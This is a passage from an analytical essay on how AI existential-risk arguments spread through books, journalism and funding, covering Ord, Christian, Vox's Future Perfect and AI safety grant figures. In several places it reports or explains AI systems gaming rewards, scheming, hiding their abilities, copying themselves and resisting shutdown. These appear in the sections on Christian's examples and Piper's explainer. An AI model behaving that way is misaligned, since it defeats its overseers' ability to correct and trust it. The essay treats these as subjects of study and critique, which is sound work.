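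The essay gives reasons for the low figures. Hitler and Stalin took over existing governments through oratory and scheming, not outstanding intellect, and a machine without a body might struggle to inspire loyalty. An AI also might not try to maximise anything, just as people often settle for what is good enough. These points are worth taking seriously, but 10% seems too low for the final step. A system that had already outwitted humanity and wanted to rule would be hard to remove. The essay suggests that its goals might change over time, but gives little reason to expect them to change in our favour.

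Ord's reliance on expert opinion is a more awkward problem. As the essay notes, AI researchers train to solve technical problems, not to forecast technology, and their predecessors in the 1950s and 1960s were wildly optimistic. Ord treated the researchers' view as a starting point because there was so little hard evidence. Many scientists would give any extraordinary claim a tiny probability until they saw proof, but he thought this was a convention for settling scientific arguments, not a sensible way to estimate a danger. Pummer considered the question open and observed that a more sceptical starting point could lower Ord's estimate of total risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 1,000.

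Koehler worried that Ord's method would make people fear whatever they understood least. Ord agreed that uncertainty alone was not enough. He said he would be much less concerned without the analogy to human intelligence and the argument that a goal-seeking machine has reason to deceive and resist people. He would also worry much less about a machine that only answered questions.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that the leading AI systems were now language models, which are not naturally agents, so the scenario he had focused on in the book didn't directly apply to them. But the largest technology companies had begun racing each other, though governments had also started to take the danger seriously. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while it was unclear whether the changes in AI and pandemics had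 raised or lowered those risks overall. He gave no new estimates because, he said, none had changed much relative to the rounding in the originals. By November 2025, according to Metacast's *Toby Ord* (2025), he was describing language models that had begun to pursue goals and even scheme after further training, which removed much of the reassurance that they were not naturally agents. When Wiblin interviewed him again in July 2026, Ord was a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.

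### Disputes about the value of the future

The New York Review of Books called the book admirable in many ways but said Ord's reasoning could make the living "moral slaves" to the future. If existential risk stays at 1 in 6 per century, humanity can expect about six more centuries. Permanently halving the risk raises that to twelve, and eliminating every risk except the natural ones raises it to 10,000. If each century of civilisation has the same value, each success makes the future longer and therefore more valuable, so the duty to spend more on protecting it never ends.

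Ord had discussed almost the same model with Wiblin and colleagues, and he accepted the surprising result that permanently halving a small risk can be worth more than halving a large one. In practice he asked for limited sacrifice, suggesting that the world spend about as much on protecting its future as on ice cream, which would still be over a hundred times what it was spending. The review found his practical proposals eminently reasonable and objected instead to where the theory might lead.

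Pummer's deeper objection was that some philosophers think creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is not good. On that view, a long future of mostly happy people could be worse than painless extinction, because some people would be miserable. Ord answered that we can't be sure this view is right, and that survival keeps our options open. Pummer replied that survival can close options too, if humanity ends up trapped in a terrible world that it can't escape even by dying out. But the original objection weakens the case for concern about AI less than the case for concern about asteroids. Pummer thought that permanent dystopia made up a larger share of the risk from AI, and almost every ethical theory condemns such a dystopia.

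Sparrow, in *Defending the far future*, a December 2020 review in *Australian Book Review*, feared that a focus on extinction would distract people from disasters that fall short of it, especially climate change. He took little comfort from the idea that some people would survive 20°C of warming. He also thought Ord was too timid about AI. Ord had argued against trying to halt the technology because a few rogue developers could ignore a ban. Sparrow pointed out that they could just as easily ignore the regulations Ord preferred.

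### Who read it

Reviewers with no professional stake in AI took the book seriously. Chivers (2020), in *How close is humanity to destroying itself?*, called it "splendid" in *The Spectator*, though he found Ord's remedies vague in places. Boudry (2020), in *Why you should read Toby Ord's new book on existential catastrophes*, admitted that he would normally dismiss talk of human extinction as sensationalism. Raines reviewed it for the magazine of Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, and Atkinson, an assistant bishop, reviewed it for *Church Times*. These are mostly elite audiences, and few of their members would have chosen a book about superintelligence.

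Chivers wrote that AI researchers saw about a 1 in 20 chance of AI causing human extinction, but the survey question covered any "extremely bad" outcome.

The book also gave effective altruists something to hand to newcomers. Wiblin said it would now be the first book he gave to anyone who wanted to understand his work. Ord signed over his entire advance and royalties to charities that protect humanity's long-term future. The book's sales figures and the number of copies his supporters gave away do not seem to be public.

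Ord had unusually good access to officials. By 2020, according to Wiblin and colleagues, he had advised three parts of the British government, including the Prime Minister's Office, as well as the US National Intelligence Council and international bodies such as the World Bank, the World Economic Forum and the World Health Organization. His advisory work is weak evidence that officials were worried about AI, because much of it concerned global health and poverty. He later recalled that a British prime minister had quoted *The Precipice* in a speech to the United Nations, which at least shows that the book had reached the top of government.

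### Publishing a book about catastrophe in a pandemic

*The Precipice* came out in Britain on 5 March 2020 and in the United States on 24 March. The New Yorker reported that Ord was checking the final proofs in mid-January when he noticed colleagues emailing each other projections about a new virus in Asia. By publication, he could not go on tour, and his publicist was asking a popular blogger to help promote the book. Some of his supporters understandably thought the pandemic had kept the launch from getting attention.

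The press coverage suggests that the pandemic did not keep the book from getting attention. An extract about pandemics was the most-read article on *The Guardian*'s American site on the day the book came out, according to Wiblin and colleagues. The day after the American launch, Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) used the book to explain the news. The publisher's synopsis, which Blackwell's reproduces, also mentioned the coronavirus. Reviews appeared for almost a year, from *The Spectator* in March 2020 to *The New York Review of Books* the following February. Ord probably lost sales at events and in closed bookshops, but a first book by an academic philosopher would have been lucky to get this much attention in an ordinary year.

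Most of that attention began with an interest in disease, and reviewers often also reported the book's estimate for AI. The New Yorker's *How Close Is Humanity to the Edge* (2020), for example, set the one-in-ten chance for AI beside the one-in-thirty chance for engineered pandemics. People who came to the book because of the virus therefore learned that its author feared AI more, but they had just lived through a pandemic and had experienced nothing comparable with AI.

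Ord hoped that Covid would serve as a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that leads people to prepare for larger ones. In his 2024 talk he conceded that this had barely happened even for pandemics, since spending on defences against the next one had been disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Covid is therefore unlikely to have led many governments to prepare for AI.

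## The Alignment Problem: present harms and future dangers in one book

*The Alignment Problem*, by the American writer on computing Brian Christian, came out in October 2020, seven months after Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Christian started from damage that software was already doing, rather than from everything humanity might lose, as Ord had. He treated a biased program for assessing defendants and a future machine that nobody can control as cases of the same failure, in which a system optimises something other than what people meant. Critics, technology executives and AI safety researchers liked the book, but reviews outside the AI safety field focused mostly on bias.

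### How Christian joined the two worries

Christian had studied computer science and philosophy and was an affiliate of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He spent four years on the book and interviewed about a hundred machine learning researchers, according to Polhemus's *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning* (2020).

Christian explained his thinking in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an interview for 80,000 Hours. When he started work on the book in 2016, two others had already given warnings, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about the distant future and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* about the present. That summer ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts which defendants will reoffend. At about the same time, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and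 others, turned abstract worries about advanced AI into problems that researchers could work on with existing systems. Christian suspected that the people behind these efforts shared the project of getting machine learning systems to do what we want.

About half of the people he asked disagreed with him. He thought opinion had since moved his way, though he was judging his own idea. He also recalled that people who told colleagues at the 2016 NIPS conference that they worked on safety got puzzled looks, but a year later the conference had a day-long workshop on the subject. This is one man's recollection, but it fits the growing support for safety research that AI Impacts found in its surveys.

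### Prophecy: a tool that predicts crime

The first of the book's three parts, "Prophecy", covers systems that make predictions, including COMPAS, and the dispute over whether COMPAS was fair to Black defendants. A hypothetical example shows why the dispute was so hard to settle. Suppose a tool labels people "high risk" or "low risk", and that 60% of those labeled high risk and 10% of those labeled low risk are later rearrested, whatever their race.

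| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Later rearrested | 40 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 60, of whom 36 are rearrested | 20, of whom 12 are rearrested |
| Labelled low risk | 40, of whom 4 are rearrested | 80, of whom 8 are rearrested |
| Labelled high risk among those never rearrested | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Among people who stay out of trouble, those in Group A are four times as likely to be labeled "high risk" as those in Group B. That sounds very unfair, even though each label means the same thing in both groups, which sounds fair. Better programming can't fully remove this conflict. Unless the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal rearrest rates, its labels can't mean the same thing in both groups if it also makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both.

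Such a tool has a second fault, which fits Christian's theme better. Courts want to know who will commit crimes, but the available records mostly show whom the police arrested. The pseudonymous blogger lsusr, who reviewed the book for LessWrong, pointed out that Black and white Americans report similar marijuana use, yet police arrest Black people for it much more often. A program that learns from those arrests will partly predict what the police do.

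Christian's clearest example of this kind of mistake comes from medicine. Shah (2020) reproduces the passage in *The Alignment Problem*, a summary written for AI safety researchers. A researcher training a program on the records of pneumonia patients noticed that it had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. Asthmatics did die less often, because doctors considered them so vulnerable that they sent them to hospital, often straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the program's advice would have treated them as outpatients, removing the care that had kept them alive. Rich Caruana, a colleague, realised that his own neural network must have learned the same rule, but in a form that nobody could easily read. The researchers never put the network into use.

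### Agency: points instead of progress

The second part, "Agency", is about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Christian told Wiblin and Harris about Danish researchers in the 1990s who wanted a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. The program would almost never get there by chance, so a reward for arriving taught it nothing. The researchers added points for moving closer, and came back after a long weekend to find the program riding in circles as fast as it could.

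Suppose arriving is worth 100 points, the destination is 100 metres away, and each metre closer earns one point. Riding straight there earns 200 points. Riding in a circle 10 metres across earns about 10 points a lap, because the program gains points while moving towards the destination and loses none while moving away. After 21 laps it has earned more than it would have by riding straight there, and it can keep going. If it also lost a point for each metre it moved away, each lap would earn nothing.

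A better-known case, which Shah lists among the book's opening stories, involved a program that OpenAI had trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. According to the TDS team's *Brian Christian* (2021), the notes to a data science podcast, the program kept looping around a set of targets for bonus points instead of finishing the race, ramming obstacles and sometimes travelling the wrong way.

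These stories are funny because the programs were harmless and the errors obvious. Another experiment in the book is closer to Russell's worry. David Ackley and Michael Littman built a simulated world in which creatures inherited their likes and dislikes and learned during their lives how to act on them. Many inherited a liking for trees, where they could hide from predators. As they got better at pursuing what they liked, they stopped leaving the trees and starved. This happened after they had reproduced, so evolution didn't remove the trait.

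The liking for trees helped clumsy creatures but killed skilled ones. This is some evidence that a flawed goal can become more dangerous as ability grows, though the simulated world was very simple and the creatures mainly harmed themselves.

### Normativity: working out what people want

In the third part, "Normativity", Christian discussed possible remedies, including Russell's idea of machines that remain uncertain about human preferences. Another is inverse reinforcement learning, a technique Russell pioneered for inferring goals from behaviour. Stanford researchers used it with a model helicopter. A pilot attempted stunts by remote control, often imperfectly, and the program inferred the intended stunt. It could then fly the stunt better than the pilot had.

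This doesn't work when people can't attempt the task, so in 2017 Amodei, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues tried asking people for judgements instead. They wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in terms of joints and momentum. The robot first moved at random. A person watched two short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The program used the choice to improve its estimate of what the person wanted, practised, and produced two more clips. After about 900 choices, which took roughly an hour, the robot could do a backflip and land it.

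Christian found this very encouraging, but he acknowledged that people couldn't specify a good society the same way, by comparing imaginary front pages from 2030. Behaviour can also be a poor guide to what someone wants. He knew a person with an alcohol addiction whose social media app had apparently learned that they stared at pictures of drinks. A system that inferred a desire for alcohol from this would be wrong about what the person wanted from life. In *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian* (Hamilton, 2024), he said that training on human feedback had aligned chatbots better than he would have imagined a couple of years earlier, though nobody knew how well it would work on more capable systems.

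### Is it really one failure?

People who work on fairness and people who work on safety sometimes study the same technical defect. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that the car's software kept switching between "cyclist" and "pedestrian" and recalculated her path from scratch each time. As far as he understood, its training data also contained no one crossing away from a crosswalk. Facial recognition systems that often fail on Black women have a similar gap in their data. A method that detects when a system faces cases its training didn't prepare it for would help both groups.

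The comparison is weaker between a sentencing tool and a machine that resists correction. A court can stop using the tool tomorrow. The tool has no plan to stay in use and gains nothing by hiding its errors. A bad tool stays in use because officials find it convenient, or because the people it hurts have little influence over them. But a machine of the kind Russell feared would resist attempts to switch it off, so people would have trouble correcting it even if they all agreed that they should. None of the present-day cases above involves a system that did this, and the Danish researchers, for example, could change the rewards.

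The word "meant" also covers two different situations. People knew what they wanted from the bicycle program, but in the fairness dispute they wanted two incompatible things, and somebody would have to choose between them even if the machine obeyed perfectly. A tool could even do exactly what a court asked and still wrong the defendant.

Christian stretched the idea further in the interview, calling climate change and inequality alignment problems too, because societies had pursued profit or GDP and left out other things they cared about. Wiblin objected that everyone already knows profit and the public interest can diverge, and that the problem persists because some groups benefit from it and the rest can't organise to stop them. Christian agreed that this was fair. The objection also applies to sentencing tools, which suggests that "misalignment" describes well how many of these harms begin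 but does little to explain why they continue.

### Accepting the book without the apocalypse

A reader could accept nearly every case in the book and still think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction. The cases show that designers often specify the wrong goal and that systems exploit the mistake. They don't establish the other steps in the argument for existential risk, such as the claim that advanced AI will pursue far-reaching goals.

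One favourable reviewer, lsusr, doubted that assumption. Lsusr read the book looking for errors and called it fantastic "in all respects", largely because most of its ideas had passed practical tests. But lsusr rejected the claim that a superintelligent machine must try to optimise the whole world, and said that the usual argument fails without it.

Christian did little to push such readers further. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had put the familiar harms first as an "on-ramp" for people who had never thought about AI safety. He expected that once they saw a program could send somebody to jail on bad data, they would find it easier to imagine "that sort of thing but worse". He preferred this to arguing the case, and had little interest in interviewing people who thought advanced AI was a century away, because he thought people who weren't worried wouldn't read the book anyway.

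This probably made the book more pleasant to read, but left the extra steps largely undefended. Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, wrote in his April 2021 review, *The Alignment Problem*, that it was hard to tell how serious a threat Christian thought unaligned AI would be. McCluskey quoted a passage in which Christian reports, without giving his own opinion, that a growing number of people in AI believe this is "*literally* how the world will end". Christian was clearer in the interview, where he said he expected gradual progress and was more hopeful than not, but thought it crazy to argue that the few people working on the problem should do something else.

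### What reviewers and prize-givers noticed

*The Alignment Problem* was very well received. In *The Wall Street Journal*, David Shaywitz stressed how often algorithms run into trouble in the real world. In a passage quoted by Norton, the book's publisher, he defines the alignment problem as a gap between intention and results. In *Nature*, Virginia Dignum compared the book favourably with *Atlas of AI*, Kate Crawford's account of the technology's human and environmental costs. The *Los Angeles Times* named *The Alignment Problem* a finalist for its 2020 science and technology book prize, as CHAI's *LA Times Names The Alignment Problem Best Science & Technology Book Finalist* announced.

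In June 2021 Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* called *The Alignment Problem* the best book he had read on "the key technical and moral questions of A.I." and interviewed Christian on his podcast. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, included it in a list of five books he had read that year (Carnevale, 2021, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella offers reading list for tech and leadership knowledge*). In October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out, the US National Academies gave Christian an award for science communication.

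The prizes and the reading list show that influential people thought the book was good, not that they shared a particular worry. The descriptions of its contents are more useful:

| Notice | Present-day subjects | Extinction or existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Description on Christian's website | Hiring, bail, parole, mortgages, medical tests, self-driving cars | One phrase, "potentially existential risks" |
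| Polhemus, for Brown University | Decisions made by machine learning in general | One phrase, "even existential risks" |
| Publishers Weekly's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) | Facial recognition, bail, parole, sentencing | None |
| CHAI's *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show* (2021) | Use by governments and companies, regulation, inequality | None |
| McCluskey's review | Gender stereotypes, fairness, advertising | Begins with AI smart enough "to subjugate us" and quotes the line about the end of the world |

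CHAI's silence is striking because Russell founded the centre to work on controlling advanced AI. Other audiences also took from the book what suited their concerns. Stanford filed an event about it under "Ethics, Equity, Inclusion", according to Stanford HAI's *Reboot* (2021). The Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* treated the book as a warning to military lawyers about autonomous weapons, which Christian had barely mentioned.

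Short reviews favour concrete examples, and reviewers may rely on the opening chapters, where Christian put the material on bias. Some of Klein's listeners may well have bought the book and finished it worried about superintelligence. But the reviews suggest that the idea of misalignment spread further than the fear of extinction. Praise for the book from a newspaper or a chief executive is therefore weak evidence of concern about existential risk, even though the book contains the argument for that concern.

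In the 80,000 Hours interview, by contrast, Wiblin spent much of the conversation on how to make more capable systems safe. He skipped the first third of the book, including the chapters on racial bias and hiring, because there wasn't time and he thought his listeners knew those problems from the news.

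## Vox's Future Perfect: a grant-funded news section

On 15 October 2018 the American news site Vox launched Future Perfect, a section that drew on effective altruism to choose its subjects, which included AI risk, malaria, factory farming and pandemics. Future Perfect covered AI risk repeatedly, while Christian and Ord each explained it to general readers in a single book. The big American newspapers gave human extinction very little space in those years.

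### How the section began

The Rockefeller Foundation supported the launch with a grant of $380,000 over 14 months, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). Kelsey Piper, one of the section's first writers, said a year later in *Future Perfect*, a talk to effective altruists, that the foundation was offering money for journalism that stepped back from the daily news. Two effective altruists at Vox, Dylan Matthews and his boss Ezra Klein, were eager to take it. They had been having the same argument since they covered Senate procedure for *The Washington Post*. Matthews would ask whether a story was really important, and Klein would reply that if they covered what was really important, they would write about nothing but malaria.

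The grant let Matthews leave the politics beat and paid for an editor, a social media manager and new writers. Piper had run the effective altruism group at Stanford as a student. The third writer at the launch was Abby Higgins.

The interest in AI came from the journalists and does not seem to have been the reason for the grant. Rockefeller's spokesman told Nieman Lab that the foundation wanted to explore the big bets that wealthy people were making against poverty. The opening articles that Nieman Lab mentioned were about Bill Gates, extreme poverty and epidemics. But in 2014 Matthews had already written a Vox article about Bostrom's argument, and Piper published *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence* on 2 November 2018, less than three weeks after the launch.

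Rockefeller did not renew the grant. Piper said the foundation had not been especially unhappy with the section, which was a stretch from the work it normally funded. The Effective Altruism Forum's user-maintained page *Future Perfect* lists the next major donors as James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020–2021 and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023.

The staff was tiny for most of this time. In February 2019 only Piper and Matthews were writing for the section, and Sigal Samuel was about to join from *The Atlantic*. Klein left Vox in November 2020, as Axios' *Ezra Klein and Lauren Williams are leaving Vox* (2020) reported. Earlier versions of the EA Forum page give the team's size as four in November 2021 and eight in December, after Vox had advertised three one-year fellowships. This growth is poor evidence of rising concern about AI in particular, because donors were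 supporting the whole mix of subjects, and at least one donor's purpose was to help animals.

### What the grant changed

Piper still worked at a newspaper reporter's pace. She described her routine in a February 2019 interview, *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). On most days she sent her editor about three ideas, and he chose one or two. She then found people to interview, wrote the article and tried to file it before going home. During the same day, she and her editor also edited the previous day's piece.

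The grant mattered more for what Piper wrote about. According to her, many departments at Vox had targets for page views, but Future Perfect did not. Vox sold advertising on the section's pages, but the section did not need a certain number of readers to survive. It could therefore cover subjects that were not in the news, which is useful for AI risk because the danger lies in the future and rarely produces an event to report.

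Piper's account of the section's traffic suggests that Vox might have covered AI risk even without grants. She said that articles on global health and development seldom got far beyond the 10,000 or so people who read nearly everything the section published, while AI "does pretty well". She also said Vox had planned to keep the writers even without grants, but would probably have moved them towards AI and plant-based meat, which had drawn more readers. If she was right, the grant mainly protected the articles on malaria and cash transfers. She was guessing, though, and a section that depended on clicks might have covered AI quite differently.

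The one large traffic figure Piper gave was for her article on the backlash against plant-based meat, which reached 2.5 million people in a few days. There seems to be no public figure for any of the AI articles, and "pretty well" could mean anything from the 10,000 regular readers to the millions who read the most popular articles.

Nobody seems to have counted the section's articles by subject either, so any figure for AI's share is a rough estimate. In early 2019 Wiblin and Harris listed ten of Piper's best articles, of which two were plainly about AI and another two probably touched on it. If AI took up a fifth of her work and the other two writers hardly covered it, it would have made up about 7% of the section's output (one fifth of one third). Piper said in her talk that "we" wrote three or four articles a week, which is roughly 180 a year. That would mean about one AI article a month,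 or about three if she meant that each writer produced that many. The true share could easily be twice as high, since a list of best articles is a crude sample and the other writers may have covered AI more than this assumes. AI probably didn't dominate the section. When Piper made the slides for her talk, she picked out articles from that day's front page about the Nobel Prize in economics, the intelligence of pigs, a basic income experiment and where to find plant-based meat.

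### The explainer of December 2018

Piper's best-known article on the subject, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, appeared on 21 December 2018. She organised it as nine questions that a sceptical newcomer might ask:

| Question | Piper's answer in brief |
|---|---|
| What is AI? | A broad term. Systems that do one thing well are gradually becoming more general |
| Could a computer be as smart as a person? | Yes, though no system was close in 2018 |
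| How could it wipe us out? | By pursuing a goal in a way that nobody intended |
| When did scientists start to worry? | In the early days of computing, with Alan Turing and Irving Good |
| Why not just switch it off? | It might hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere |
| What are people doing about it? | Very little. About 50 people worked full time on technical safety |
| Is it likelier to kill us all than climate change? | Most experts think so, but climate forecasts are more certain |
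| Could AI be benevolent? | Yes, if people manage to design it that way |
| How worried should we be? | Worried enough to do the research |

Piper started with harms that Vox readers already knew about, such as biased predictions of who will reoffend and websites that make money by being addictive. She credited Rosie Campbell, of Russell's centre at Berkeley, with the idea that these were small versions of the larger danger. Two years later, Christian also started with bias and moved on to catastrophe.

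Piper then asked readers to imagine a machine whose goal is to estimate some number with high confidence. It realizes that it could be more confident if it used all the computers in the world, and that it could use them all if there were no people, so it releases a biological weapon and then continues its calculations. To show that this kind of mistake had real precedents, she cited a list kept by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. In one experiment, researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump, and measured how far their feet rose above the ground. Instead of jumping, the creatures grew into tall poles and flipped over, which raised their feet high off the ground.

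For the step from silly mistakes to dangerous ones, Piper relied on a paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who made much the same case as Bostrom's instrumental convergence. She explained it through a chess program:

1. The program takes an opponent's piece because this makes a win more likely.
2. If it sees a way to evaluate positions faster, it will use that too, for the same reason.
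3. If it sees a way to get more computing power, it will take it.
4. If it notices somebody about to turn off the computer in the middle of a game, and can prevent it, it will.

This example clearly shows how a machine could resist people without hating them, but its later steps depend on larger assumptions. An ordinary chess program chooses among legal moves, none of which affects its off switch. It would reach the fourth step only if somebody built it to reason about its own hardware and act outside the game. The example assumes that people would build general agents of this kind, which was one of the main points in dispute.

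Piper also overstated her evidence. She wrote that goal-driven systems will preserve themselves and accumulate resources, and that they "already do that", through odd glitches in games. But the glitches she had described showed programs exploiting a badly designed score, and none involved a program protecting itself from being turned off.

The article was stronger on the objection that advanced AI was too far away to matter. Piper conceded that self-driving cars were still mediocre after billions of dollars of investment, and that many programs needed large amounts of carefully structured data. But she replied that a shortage of computing power had held the field back for most of its history. Several methods that had seemed useless worked once researchers could run them on more powerful computers, and the cost of computing was still falling about tenfold every ten years. Later progress supported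 her reply, because the language models of the next few years came largely from applying known methods on a much larger scale.

She suggested that a clever machine might avoid being switched off by pretending to be less able than it was, so that researchers would give it more time and data. She thought keeping it off the internet would help, but that companies would want it online to make money, and everyone's safety would depend on the least cautious developer. Some readers hoped that a smarter machine would work out morality for itself, but she answered that it could understand human values without adopting them. Melanie Mitchell disputed this in *The New York Times* the following year.

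Piper's answer on climate change is less convincing. She wrote that most experts in AI thought AI carried a much larger risk of total extinction than climate change did, but her reason was that analysts of existential risk considered climate change unlikely to kill everyone. Those analysts were a small group who mostly did not work in AI.

She treated the sceptics fairly but was perhaps too eager to count them as allies. She noted that Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued against fearing AI but still wanted people to work on precautions, and she took this as a sign of growing common ground. But a researcher could support such work, or sign the 2015 open letter, while considering the danger remote.

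Piper gave no probability of disaster in the article and concluded that, whether or not humanity should be afraid, "we should definitely be doing our homework". That conclusion needs much less support than a claim that catastrophe is likely, and a reader who doubted half the steps in the argument could still accept it.

### What happened to the article, and who read it

Vox appears to have updated the explainer nearly two years after it first appeared, since Open Philanthropy's list of press coverage, *In the News*, dates it October 2020. In November 2020 the *EA Handbook*, a set of introductory readings for effective altruists, included a link to it. Giving Compass, a website for donors, summarised it and asked how donors could help fill the gap in policy planning that Piper had described. Piper returned to the subject in *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating* (2022).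 The AI Impacts surveys support that headline only for a minority of researchers.

None of this shows how many readers changed their minds. Piper doubted that a single 2,000-word article could do much to change anyone's understanding of a complicated idea, and hoped only that some people would go on to read more. Her aim was also partly social. She asked Wiblin and Harris to imagine a young person telling friends and family about a plan to work on AI safety. Friends and family who had seen the subject in the news might call it important, while others might think of a "weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing". A section that published on AI every month or so could plausibly make the topic sound more normal without persuading many people that extinction was likely.

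There is some evidence that Future Perfect increased donations to charities. GiveWell, which recommends charities, asks donors why they gave, and those who mentioned Vox gave about $250,000 in 2018. Future Perfect existed for only the last eleven weeks of that year, but those weeks included the season when most people donate. Nobody seems to have a similar measure of the effect of its AI coverage. Piper also said that Barack Obama had recommended some of the section's articles and that senators often shared those about their own policies. This suggests that the section had elite readers, but she did not name any AI articles among those recommended or shared.

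Other general outlets also ran the argument, usually in single pieces. In 2020 the magazine *Nautilus* published an extract on AI from Ord's book. That December, *The Apocalyptic Threat from Artificial Intelligence Isn’t Science Fiction* (2020), an essay in the online magazine Quillette, called for people to start planning a response at once. Quillette's politics are far from Vox's, so the essay suggests that interest in the danger was not confined to liberal publications. An editor can accept one such essay out of curiosity, but Vox made a much larger commitment by employing a staff writer whose regular beat included AI.

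### Donors, a movement and editorial independence

A grant-funded newsroom may hesitate to publish stories that would upset its donors. Piper said that Rockefeller had given the journalists very little editorial direction. She also said that the section would probably refuse money from the Centre for Effective Altruism or directly from Open Philanthropy, because readers, and possibly the writers themselves, might then doubt that the writers were free to say what they thought. Vox later promised in an ethics statement to keep editorial decisions separate from fundraising and to disclose writers' own donations where relevant. Piper had already disclosed in the explainer that she gave money to MIRI in 2017 and 2018.

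The line was less clear in practice. Animal Charity Evaluators, which became a donor in 2020, had close ties to effective altruism, and Piper had earlier interviewed its staff for an article on which kinds of animal advocacy work. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, lists a foundation belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, among Vox's donors. The first case bears on the coverage of animals and the second concerns Vox as a whole, but neither is evidence that anyone paid for articles about AI.

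Disclosure also does little about a shared outlook. Piper said that she, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists, that she had taken the job for that reason, and that she found many of her stories by reading the movement's forum. The section's name was chosen partly to keep some distance from the movement, and Piper maintained that its work was still journalism. If GiveWell turned out to be buying yachts with donors' money, she said, Future Perfect would cover it in detail. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of hiding bad news, but AI risk was on the section's list of important subjects because effective altruists had put it there. The section is therefore good evidence that a niche audience had found a way into a mainstream outlet, but much weaker evidence that editors outside the movement had come to share its worry.

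Some effective altruists had the opposite fear, that publicity would do harm. Piper explained this by comparing two stories about AI. In the simple one, technology companies are about to do something stupid and governments should regulate them first. In the more complicated one, anyone who builds advanced AI, including a careful government or a non-profit, will run into technical problems that ordinary regulation may not fix. If journalists taught millions of people the simple story, that might later make the harder problem more difficult to solve. Piper took this concern seriously enough to invite her audience to email her when an article seemed likely to cause trouble. This went beyond the usual request for corrections, because she was asking members of a movement to judge how her work affected their cause, and a critic could fairly say it brought her too close to them.

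Critics have also attacked the section from the left. In August 2025 The Nation dismissed Piper's Future Perfect columns as "tech-boosting". That label fits the 2018 explainer poorly, since the piece was about how AI might kill everyone.

### The section by 2026

The people who started Future Perfect have left. Piper joined The Argument, a new liberal publication, in August 2025, according to Semafor's *The left gets a new publication*, and The Argument's *The Team* lists AI as part of her beat. Matthews left for Open Philanthropy that October, according to Roush's *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing* (2025). Bryan Walsh, who had joined the section by the end of 2021, moved to the same organisation, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, in August 2026. These moves will not reassure anyone who thought the section was too close to the movement's funders, though they came years after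 the articles of 2018–2021.

Lupa Systems (2026), James Murdoch's holding company, announced on 8 July that it had completed its purchase of Vox, along with *New York Magazine* and a podcast network. Six weeks later Vox laid off four employees and narrowed its coverage to five areas, which Katz (2026), in *Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition*, listed as changes in society, shifting power, everyday economics, wellbeing and the natural world. AI is not one of the five, though it could fit under several of them. A source told Katz that the layoffs were unrelated to the sale. Future Perfect seems to have survived until at least 24 August, when Roush (2026), in *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*, described it in the present tense as covering the people, policies and forces that could improve the future.

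## What grant records show about money for AI safety

Spending on AI safety kept growing after the publicity of 2014–2015, so concern can't have receded in every audience. But most of the money came from a few rich people, and the biggest regular donor, Open Philanthropy, looked for problems that others were ignoring. Its grants would probably have continued even if the public had never heard of the subject.

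### Spending from 2014 to 2017

Sebastian Farquhar, an effective altruist, estimated the field's total spending in a guest post, AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017):

| Year | Estimated spending | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | 87% |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | 100% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | 60% |

In 2014, two organisations, MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, did almost all the work on AI safety. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes. Most of these must have been tiny, because MIRI had a budget of $1.75 million and the others averaged under $100,000 each.

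Farquhar counted organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. If an organisation also did other work, he estimated what share of its budget went to AI safety. He left out people working on near-term AI policy, and computer scientists who studied the reliability or transparency of software for other reasons. This narrow definition makes the figures better evidence of concern about superintelligence, because an engineer who checks aircraft software may not be worried about it.

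Farquhar also tried to count money in the year recipients spent it rather than the year donors promised it. For the grants that the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015, mostly with Elon Musk's money, he assumed that recipients spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Since the awards totaled about $7 million, this schedule implies spending of up to $2.6 million in 2016, when the whole field's spending rose by about $3.3 million. Much of the growth in 2016 may therefore have been a delayed effect of the enthusiasm of January 2015. Farquhar warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when several academic grants would end.

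His figures for companies are the roughest. He guessed how much time individual researchers spent on safety and counted each full-time job as $300,000 a year. Google DeepMind, which had three or four such jobs at the end of 2016, would come to roughly $1 million. By this method, a researcher who left a thinly funded non-profit for OpenAI would count for about ten times as much spending as before, even if their views had not changed. Several researchers made moves of this kind.

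### Why Open Philanthropy chose a neglected cause

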